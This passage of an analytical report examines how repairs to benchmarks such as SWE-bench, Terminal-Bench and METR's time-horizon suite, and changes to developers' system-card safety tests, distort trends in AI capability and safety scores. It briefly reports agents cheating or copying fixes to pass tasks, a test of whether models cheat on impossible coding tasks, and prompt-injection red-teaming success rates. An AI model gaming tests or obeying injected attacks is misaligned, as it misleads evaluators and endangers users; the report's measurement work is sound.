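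Pass rates on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Both reviews classed roughly a quarter of the tasks as too strict, underspecified or misleading, so an agent that solved only the remaining tasks would score at most about 77%. The agent that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the faulty tasks, whether by guessing well, remembering the answer or looking it up.

Users had raised some of these problems earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already removed the test after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how one user audited the full set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The user had reported the problem to the maintainers and got no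 reply.

SWE-bench Verified is still in use, and its name now covers several different tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results, based on the 484 tasks that work on Epoch AI's systems. CAISI's figures cover 498 tasks. Epoch AI also made major changes to its harness in February 2026 and kept the same title, but it discloses the changes at the top of the page.

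### What filtering, repairing and replacing do to a trend

Filtering does the least damage to old results, because testers who kept a result for each task can drop the bad tasks from every model's average without running anything again. Suppose an agent solved 400 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 80%, and none of the 82 faulty ones. It would score 96% on the remaining 418 tasks. If 30 of its successes were on faulty tasks, it would score 89%. Every score in the series has to be recalculated on the new set, because a filtered score beside an unfiltered one could suggest a large jump in ability.

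Filtering can also lower scores. Marten and the other maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3.0 removed eight of its 74 tasks, including two that every recent model solved every time. Removing only those two would lower the score of an agent that had solved 25 of the 74 tasks, including both, from 33.8% to 31.9%. The maintainers removed another two because models refused to do them. This is reasonable for a test of skill, but it means the benchmark no longer records those refusals, which a safety evaluator might want to track.

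Repair keeps more of the original test, but old results on the repaired tasks no longer count. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, results on the 61 untouched tasks remain comparable if the rest of the setup is the same, and older agents need to be rerun only on the other 28. But two teams can repair the same fault in different ways. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM, had already published its own corrected copy, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to describe what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer.

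Z.ai had also adapted the environments to run under Claude Code, and reported that this change alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A score on "the corrected Terminal-Bench" could therefore come from either of two tests, one of which was adapted to Claude Code.

Replacing a benchmark's tasks ends its old trend in scores. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 announcement gives results for six models, which scored between 74.6% and 83.8% on version 2.1 and between 14.3% and 33.8% on version 3.0. The new tasks separate the best models better, since Claude Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. But the 50-point difference between Fable 5's two scores does not mean the model got worse, and older models would probably score so close to zero on version 3.0 that running them would show little about past progress.

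| Response | Examples | What happens to old scores | What continuing the trend takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | SWE-bench Verified | Results on the kept tasks still count | Recalculated averages for every model |
| Repair | Terminal-Bench 2.1, CVE-Bench 2.0 | Results on changed tasks no longer count | Old agents regraded or rerun on those tasks |
| Replace | SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 3.0 | No old result carries over | Old agents rerun on the whole new set |

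None of these methods guarantees a sound benchmark. Engineers filtered SWE-bench Verified, but 82 faulty tasks remained. SWE-bench Pro, which replaced it, had a larger share of faulty tasks. Repair is usually best for supporting a claim about change over time, since it corrects known errors and leaves most of the test in place. Filtering is better when nobody can rerun the old models. If most of the answers have leaked, only new tasks will help.

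### Continual repair and its cost

Terminal-Bench's maintainers now want to repair the benchmark continuously. Their *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that many agent benchmarks are broken in subtle ways and stay broken until people abandon them. New agents keep finding new solutions and new ways to cheat, so no amount of checking before release can catch everything. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is good evidence for this, because it still had problems after people had checked it carefully.

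The plan sorts each change by its effect on earlier runs, so a leaderboard can move to a new version for much less than the cost of a full rerun. If a change affects what the agent works with, the agent has to run the task again. If only the grader has changed, the maintainers can regrade the agent's saved work, which version 3.0 makes possible by running the grader in a separate environment. If the change shouldn't affect scores, the old result stands.

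One objection to repairing benchmarks is that each repair produces a new test, so a trend never gets more than a few points long. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions of Terminal-Bench between May 2025 and August 2026. Version 4.0 came a month after 3.0 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. The maintainers' rules require new runs after a change of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) for its results on version 4.0, and a run of that size costs $9,600 according to Snorkel AI's table. Rerunning every older model after every update would be expensive, and it would be impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn.

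Defenders of repairs can argue that a benchmark may change even when nobody edits it. OSWorld is the clearest example, because websites changed and tasks broke while the benchmark's text stayed the same. Terminal-Bench is weaker evidence than its 12 drifted tasks suggest, because repairing the tasks whose only problem was drift did not raise agents' scores. The better argument for repairing Terminal-Bench is that its original errors were large, and keeping them would have made scores consistent over time but still wrong.

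The sorting rules also depend on someone judging correctly which changes matter. Marten's scheme allows old results to be reused after a dependency is pinned to one version. But if the dependency had been changing before then, earlier agents may have faced different versions of the task, and their reused scores on the new leaderboard will reflect that difference.

Harbor, the platform that hosts the benchmark, asks developers to cite the exact version of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and its matching leaderboard. This makes it easier to spot comparisons that mix versions, but it doesn't supply the runs needed to compare models on the same version. Keeping the old version open helps more. Harbor's Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard still had 22 entries in September 2026, after version 4.0 had come out, so a tester could add a new model to the older series. However, the top score in that series was already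 87.4%, which leaves little room to show further improvement.

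## How METR's time horizon trend changed with its task suite

A percentage score stops being useful once the best agents get close to 100%. METR, a research non-profit, avoids this problem by reporting the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In 2026, METR changed its tasks, harness and statistics, and published enough detail for readers to estimate how each change affected the trend.

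### From human task times to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. To find how long each task takes humans, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If there is no usable human time, an expert usually estimates one. The model then attempts each task several times, and code marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

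METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and the slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve.

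The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

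METR plots each model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In METR's original data, the doubling time was about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

A model that can't complete long tasks alone is less likely to cause serious harm without human help, though a long time horizon doesn't make a model dangerous. *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists among METR's aims better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 as a big step forward in assessing that risk.

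The speed of progress can also affect safety decisions. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI plausibly explains the speed-up. The policy doesn't define progress by time horizons, but anyone who used them to check the threshold would need a reliable doubling time.

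### The January 2026 revision

METR's second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, so only 102 of the 228 carried over unchanged. It made most of the removals and alterations because tasks had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy for agents to pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

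METR's announcement gives estimates from both versions for seven models.

| Model | Released | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
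| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Version 1.1 lowered the horizons of both old models and raised those of all five recent ones, which makes the trend line steeper. If it had lengthened every horizon by 20%, the line would have moved up and the doubling time would have stayed the same. Over the 29 months from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on version 1.0, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On version 1.1 it grew 61-fold, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. GPT-4's lower horizon and GPT-5's higher one contribute equally to the difference in doublings.

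METR's fit to all models released since 2023 shows the same effect. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means 26% more doublings per year, although METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, which is about how much the doubling time shrank. In a year, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

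The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR acknowledges that this is limited reassurance, because the interval reflects how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share many tasks, so their estimates should have been closer together. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

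The GPT-4 estimates may also have been especially unstable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. If a model does about equally well on 4-minute and 15-minute tasks, a small change in its success rate can change its estimated 50% time horizon a lot. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in that range, so the early part of the post-2023 line depends on some of the least stable estimates.

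### The effect of the harness

METR changed its harness at the same time as its tasks, moving from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses and three of them on the new tasks in both. Those three models therefore have all four scores described in the invented example of attack rates, one for each combination of task suite and harness. The table gives them as time horizons in minutes.

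| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the harness explained a relatively small share of the changes, and that most came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs. The two harnesses give very similar results on the new tasks. For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon in either harness. Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones.

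GPT-4o fits METR's conclusion less well, because its figures don't show that the tasks mattered more. Changing either the tasks or the harness alone lowered its horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 6, and changing both lowered it only a little further. METR also compared success rates task by task and found that both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks. It took this as reasonable evidence that these two models were sensitive to the harness, including its prompts.

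The change of harness may also have steepened the trend. The other two models in the comparison on old tasks were Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon fell from 289 to 270. A trend line fitted to all five models by release date gives a doubling time of about 122 days in Vivaria and 105 days in Inspect. With only five models, this difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the effect of the new tasks.

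Even within one version, METR's setup can vary from model to model. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and then chooses a suitable harness, which may be a developer's own, such as Claude Code or Codex. This makes sense for estimating risk, since an evaluator wants to know what a model can do with good tools. However, the trend therefore includes improvements in harnesses as well as in models.

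### The models that METR did not rerun

Re-running older models on the new task suite is the most direct way to keep the trend comparable, but METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the harness because of how it makes models call tools. Others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend much.

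Even for the 14 models, METR did not always use the same software. It tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew both models, so neither has a result from Inspect.

For the long-run trend, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with its new estimates for later models. The combined line has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old line. This match is only limited confirmation, because both fits use the same three earliest points, and points at the end of a line have a large influence on its slope. If GPT-3.5's estimate had fallen as much as GPT-4's did on the new tasks, the combined line would be steeper. METR marks the three old estimates in a different colour on its chart and says that it can't directly compare the two versions' growth rates over the whole period.

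Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, argues in a January 2026 note for METR that such uncertainty hardly matters, because the slope is "pretty similar" whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Whether the difference matters depends on how precise a slope one needs. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, there are 15.2 doublings if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 12.6 if it was three seconds, so the doubling time would differ by about a fifth. Fitting the trend to all the models would reduce this difference, and growth is plainly exponential in both cases, but a difference of a fifth is about as large as the one METR's revision produced.

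### A mistake in the curve fitting

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting software that was unrelated to the tasks or the harness. The software had penalized steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every model's estimated success rate fall too gradually as tasks got longer. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve reaches 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer tasks. For a weak model, the same penalty tends to move the 50% point to shorter tasks.

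The mistake had therefore made strong models look stronger and weak models look weaker, which exaggerated the growth between them. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or about a quarter of the growth that the January revision had added between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR calculated the 131-day and 89-day doubling times before the correction, so the corrected times are probably slightly longer.

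METR could apply this correction to saved results without rerunning any model. But the estimates for the strongest models still depended heavily on how METR analysed the results. With the error fixed, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though a model with those results would be better. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

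Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Those tasks could have leaked into its training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

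The suite no longer had enough tasks that were hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon and calls the benchmark nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

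### The new tasks of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on METR's next set of tasks. The added tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

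Progress can appear to have sped up or slowed down depending on which earlier doubling time is compared with the one from the new tasks. If the new tasks gave a hypothetical doubling time of 110 days, progress would appear to have sped up only if the earlier figure were longer than that.

| Earlier estimate | Doubling time | How 110 days would look |
|---|---|---|
| Combined long-run line, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | Much faster |
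| Version 1.0, models since 2023 | 165 days | Faster |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | Somewhat faster |
| Version 1.0, models since 2024 | 109 days | The same |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | Slower |

Newsroom America has already mixed up these baselines. It states that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the figure was about seven months. Four months is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023, and a reader who used it as the baseline would see only a slight acceleration in the invented example.

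Individual models' horizons may not be comparable across versions either. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on version 1.1. If a later model had a longer horizon on the new tasks, it might be more capable, but the 12-hour estimate might also have been too low, or the new tasks might be easier than old ones that take humans the same time. It would be hard to tell which because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

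Nguyen and Fithian had warned of this problem a month earlier. They see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty for an AI will stay the same for tasks longer than the current ones. If difficulty rises more slowly with human time among the new tasks, the same improvement in a model will produce more doublings of its time horizon. They recommend plotting estimated difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks, because a straight-line fit won't reveal a bend in the relationship.

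A doubling time from the new tasks can't be compared directly with earlier ones to show that progress has sped up or slowed down. A fair comparison would run the same models on both suites, using only models that both can measure reliably, and calculate a doubling time for each suite over the same period. Any difference between the two would then come from the tasks or the harness.

The new report also covers work that is harder to score. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time based on checkable tasks shouldn't be applied to such work.

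### Exponential growth at an uncertain rate

The claim that horizons have grown exponentially has held up well. In the 32 months between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on version 1.0 and 91-fold on version 1.1. No error METR has found comes close to explaining growth of that size. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their analysis gives it some support. When they estimated each model's general ability on the tasks and rescaled it to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. The upward trend therefore doesn't depend on measuring ability in hours.

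Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement in underlying ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can therefore stay constant while the underlying ability grows faster or slower.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that changes all human times by the same proportion also changes every model's horizon by that proportion, so it doesn't affect the doubling time.

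But these variations all reanalyse existing results. When METR changed the tasks and the harness in its January revision, the doubling time since 2023 moved by about 20%. The post also says METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, though this couldn't be tested. That would understate the length of long tasks relative to easy ones, and so understate the rate of growth. Kwa raises a similar worry about the longest tasks, most of which have only estimated human times. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

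An uncertainty this large could affect whether a threshold like Anthropic's appears to have been met. In the invented example, doubling every 110 days would be 1.8 times (nearly twice) as fast as the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, but only 1.2 times as fast as doubling every 131 days.

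## Safety results across developers' successive reports

METR published old and new estimates for the same models, so readers can calculate how much its revision changed the trend. Developers' own safety results are harder to follow over time because they appear in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, and each card covers one release. To find a trend, readers have to compare several cards and check whether the tests match.

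Anthropic usually prints results for older models next to those of the new one in its cards, so readers can see whether an older model's score has changed since the last card. But one company's cards can't show how common such changes are among developers.

### A rise from 64% to 94%

In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model plays a user in a long conversation about suicide or self-harm, and a grader decides whether the tested model responded appropriately throughout. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports scores of 94% for the new model and 64% for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A web summary of the card's appendix, *Section 8*, attributes the improvement to updated graders. If the updated graders explain the whole increase, the new model might be no safer than Opus 4.6.

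Anthropic had split one grader into two, one for suicide and one for self-harm, partly to catch models that were slow to refer users to crisis services. But it appears to have graded both models the new way. Opus 4.6 scored 82% on this test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in February, and 64% in April. A note under the April table attributes such differences to evaluation updates. The April card doesn't specify whether Anthropic held new conversations with Opus 4.6 or regraded the saved ones.

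The summary is still partly right. Opus 4.6 scored 82% on the February version of the test, so no model could have led it by more than 18 points there. In April, Mythos Preview led it by 30 points. Sampling error aside, at least 12 points of that lead depended on the new version. The exact number is unknown because Anthropic doesn't give Mythos Preview's score under the old grader.

The scores moved again in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on June 30.

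| | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February card | 82% | – | – | – |
| April card | 64% | 76% | 94% | – |
| June card | – | 74% | 70% | 63% |

Mythos Preview's score fell 24 points in under three months, while Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed. A test that had become harder for every model would have lowered both scores. One disclosed difference is that the June figures for Mythos models come only from runs in which the model reasons before answering, while those for Sonnet and Opus models average runs with and without reasoning. The simulated user may also have changed. Claude Opus 4.1 played the user in at least one conversation printed in the February card, and Claude Opus 4.6 played that role in June.

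The test is also small. The margins of error in April are consistent with about 50 conversations per model. Anthropic normally ran each test case ten times, so there were probably only about five cases, and grading one of them differently could move a score by 20 points. The published margins are also too narrow if the ten runs of a case tend to give similar results.

Even the direction of the trend depends on the setup. In June, Sonnet 5 scored 11 points lower than Sonnet 4.6 without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude on its consumer site, but 8 points higher with them (90% against 82%). The first comparison is more relevant to developers who build products on the bare model, and the second to people who use the site. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely corrected by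 changing those instructions.

### Simple harmful requests

Anthropic's oldest harmful-request test sends the model a single message that clearly violates the company's usage policy and measures how often the response is harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, published in May, reports a score of 98.43% from an automatic grader. Mythos Preview scored 97.84% in April 2026, and Sonnet 5 scored 96.65% that June. Read in order, these figures suggest that the share of harmful responses more than doubled in 13 months.

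Much of that could come from changes to the questions. Anthropic added a category on explosives and, in April, one on illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time. On a harder set of prompts without the drug category, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 scored within 0.2 points of each other.

The same model's score also fell between April and June. With reasoning switched on in both cases, Mythos Preview went from 97.35% to 95.86%, so its share of harmful responses rose from 2.65% to 4.14%. On tests where nearly every response is harmless, what Anthropic calls a "routine evaluation update" can change scores by more than the difference between two generations of models.

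### Two tests of harmful work by agents

Anthropic also tests whether Claude refuses harmful work when acting as an agent. One test gives it malicious programming requests, such as writing malware, in the coding tool Claude Code. The table compares what Anthropic declared about this test and about the suicide and self-harm conversations. The October entry comes from Anthropic (2026), a web page that summarises the cards for its autumn models.

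| Test and date | Declared changes | Grader | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, February | None on this topic | A rubric for each test case | Three in the same table |
| Suicide and self-harm, April | One grader split into two | Two new graders | Two, with a new score for Opus 4.6 |
| Suicide and self-harm, June | Routine updates, Mythos models tested only with reasoning | A rubric for each risk area | Five, with a new score for Mythos Preview |
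| Malicious coding, April | 12 harder cases, Claude Code's standing instructions always on | Not named | Two, with lower scores than before |
| Malicious coding, June | Unspecified updates | Not named | Four, with new scores for at least two |
| Malicious coding, October | None | Not named | Haiku 4.5, with no word on whether it ran again |

In April, Anthropic explained that older models often complied with the new requests to create ransomware, so their scores were lower than in earlier cards. A reader who compared Opus 4.6's score from February with Mythos Preview's from April would therefore have underestimated the improvement.

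Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 80.9% in April to 76.6% in June, probably because the testing setup changed. The April run included a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious, and the June run left out extra safeguards of this kind. The refusal rate of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had tested without the reminder in April, fell by only half a percentage point.

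In the other test, Claude is given control of a computer and asked to carry out 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. This test seems to have stayed the same. In June, Anthropic described the tasks as unchanged, the scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview did not change, and the October summary gives the same number of tasks in the same three areas. The next table shows refusal rates on both tests for the newest model of each family in each document.

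| | April | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding, Opus | 83.3% (4.6) | 95.2% (4.8) | 81.0% (5.5) |
| Malicious coding, Sonnet | 80.9% (4.6) | 92.4% (5) | 85.2% (5.5) |
| Malicious coding, Mythos | 96.7% (Preview) | 90.3% (5) | 88.5% (5.1) |
| Computer tasks, Opus | 87.1% (4.6) | 81.7% (4.8) | 79.5% (5.5) |
| Computer tasks, Sonnet | 84.8% (4.6) | 84.7% (5) | 79.5% (5.5) |
| Computer tasks, Mythos | 93.8% (Preview) | 85.7% (5) | 87.5% (5.1) |

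On the computer tasks, all three families refused less in October than in April, by 5 to 8 points. With only 112 tasks, any one of these falls could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of improvement. This series is more trustworthy than the other, and its results are less favorable.

A slow decline is easy to miss when each card compares a model mainly with its immediate predecessors. The June card accurately describes Sonnet 5 as nearly identical to Sonnet 4.6 on this test. In other cards, Anthropic describes Opus 5's behaviour in long conversations as in line with Opus 4.8's and reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5. Every statement in a series like this could be accurate even if the last model was clearly worse than the first.

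The malicious coding scores are harder to interpret. Sonnet 5.5's rate in October is 7 points below Sonnet 5's in June, but the October summary includes no model from the June table, so readers can't tell whether the test had changed. It had 61 prompts both times.

### Attackers trained on last year's model

Prompt injection tests include an attacker, and Anthropic's attackers have changed a lot. Its coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. In April, Shade succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 0.1% of single attempts when the model did not reason first. In June, it succeeded in 45.3% of attempts against the same model, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

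Gray Swan's attacker had practised on Sonnet 4.6, among other models, before the June test, and Anthropic warns in a footnote that Sonnet 4.6's result is not directly comparable. The attacker had not practised on Sonnet 5, which had a rate of 0.3%. Sonnet 5 looks about 150 times safer than Sonnet 4.6 within the June card but slightly less safe if we compare its June rate with Sonnet 4.6's April rate, and neither comparison is fair.

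A contest reported in the same card gives a better estimate because it doesn't depend on an attacker built around the older model. Human attackers competed for prizes without knowing which model they faced. They succeeded in 1.41% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19% against Sonnet 5, which is still about a sevenfold improvement.

In the October summary, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 58% of coding attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. The attacker had trained against "previous Claude models". If Haiku 4.5 was among them, part of this gain has the same cause as Sonnet 5's gain.

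Anthropic's other main prompt injection test, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, changed twice. In April, Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading mistakes and warned that the scores might differ from those in earlier cards, but did not say by how much. In June, Anthropic replaced it as the main comparison with a new benchmark of 28 attack scenarios, because Claude models were scoring close to perfect.

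### Corrections after publication

A card can also change after readers have cited it. The May 2025 card for Opus 4 contained wrong numbers for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test of whether a model cheats when a programming task has no honest solution. Anthropic published the right numbers in the Opus 4.1 card on August 5, but did not correct the original card until four weeks later, on September 2.

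Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported that the company had trained the model on only the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, but it had also trained on the public test questions. The first version of the card charted the model's scores on those test questions. Anthropic replaced them with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

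Another correction changed which model a safety result was attributed to, but not the test. In a December 2025 blog post, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time when it took over a difficult conversation about suicide or self-harm. A footnote in the Opus 4.6 card explains that the figure came from an earlier version of the model.

Most other corrections were tiny. In March 2026, a better method of detecting cheating lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 records a drop from 74.72% to 74.01% for the same reason. Both times, Anthropic marked the suspect answers wrong instead of running the questions again. For a version of Opus 4.6 that used several agents, it blocked the leaks and reran 11 suspect questions, and 8 of the answers were still right. Marking every suspect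 answer wrong therefore probably lowers a score slightly too much.

In one edit to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the description of a test, but changed no scores. Someone who had followed the original description would have given their own model too few tokens.

Anthropic lists these edits with dates at the front of each card, so they are easy to trace. It gives less detail about the routine updates to older models' scores, though these were far larger. The BrowseComp corrections were all under one point, while Mythos Preview's score on the suicide and self-harm test fell by 24 points.

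### When the threshold changes

A developer can also keep its tests the same and change the result that would require stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons of mass destruction, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for instance by speeding up existing work. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold, but repeated an earlier warning that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It said this was because models were approaching or passing the scores it had used to rule the thresholds out, and because parts of the thresholds were very hard to measure.

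By June, the higher threshold was called CB-2 and covered only chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can do the work of the few world-leading specialists whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-resourced team using the model would no longer need to recruit such a specialist.

The new wording is more practical because testers can compare a model with human experts, while "substantial" help to a state programme is much harder to measure. In one CB-2 test, Sonnet 5 had to model and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 skilled people.

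The change makes earlier and later verdicts hard to compare because they concern different capabilities. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing any of its members might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic leaves this possibility open for Sonnet 5. It concludes that the model gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much it might speed up those who already have the expertise. Matching "does not cross" verdicts from before and after the change are therefore weak evidence that the risk stayed the same.

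The evidence behind a verdict also varies. For several dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the highest score among snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. This is cautious, but testing more snapshots raises the expected maximum even if the models are equally capable. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological and chemical skills, since more capable models already existed. For Haiku 5.5, it concluded that the model did not meet CB-2 because stronger models had not. This inference is sensible if the earlier verdicts were right, but it does not independently check them.

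Critics have pointed to a similar problem with verbal ratings, which can stay the same even when the reported risk rises. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic kept its rating of alignment risk (the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend) at "very low", but said the risk was higher than before Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this risk keeps rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety. In August 2026, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity testing.

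### A fixed test on twelve open models

Safety scores can also change because the models themselves change. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the test fixed and changed only the model. They tested three successive generations from each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals. They averaged each score over three wordings of the prompt.

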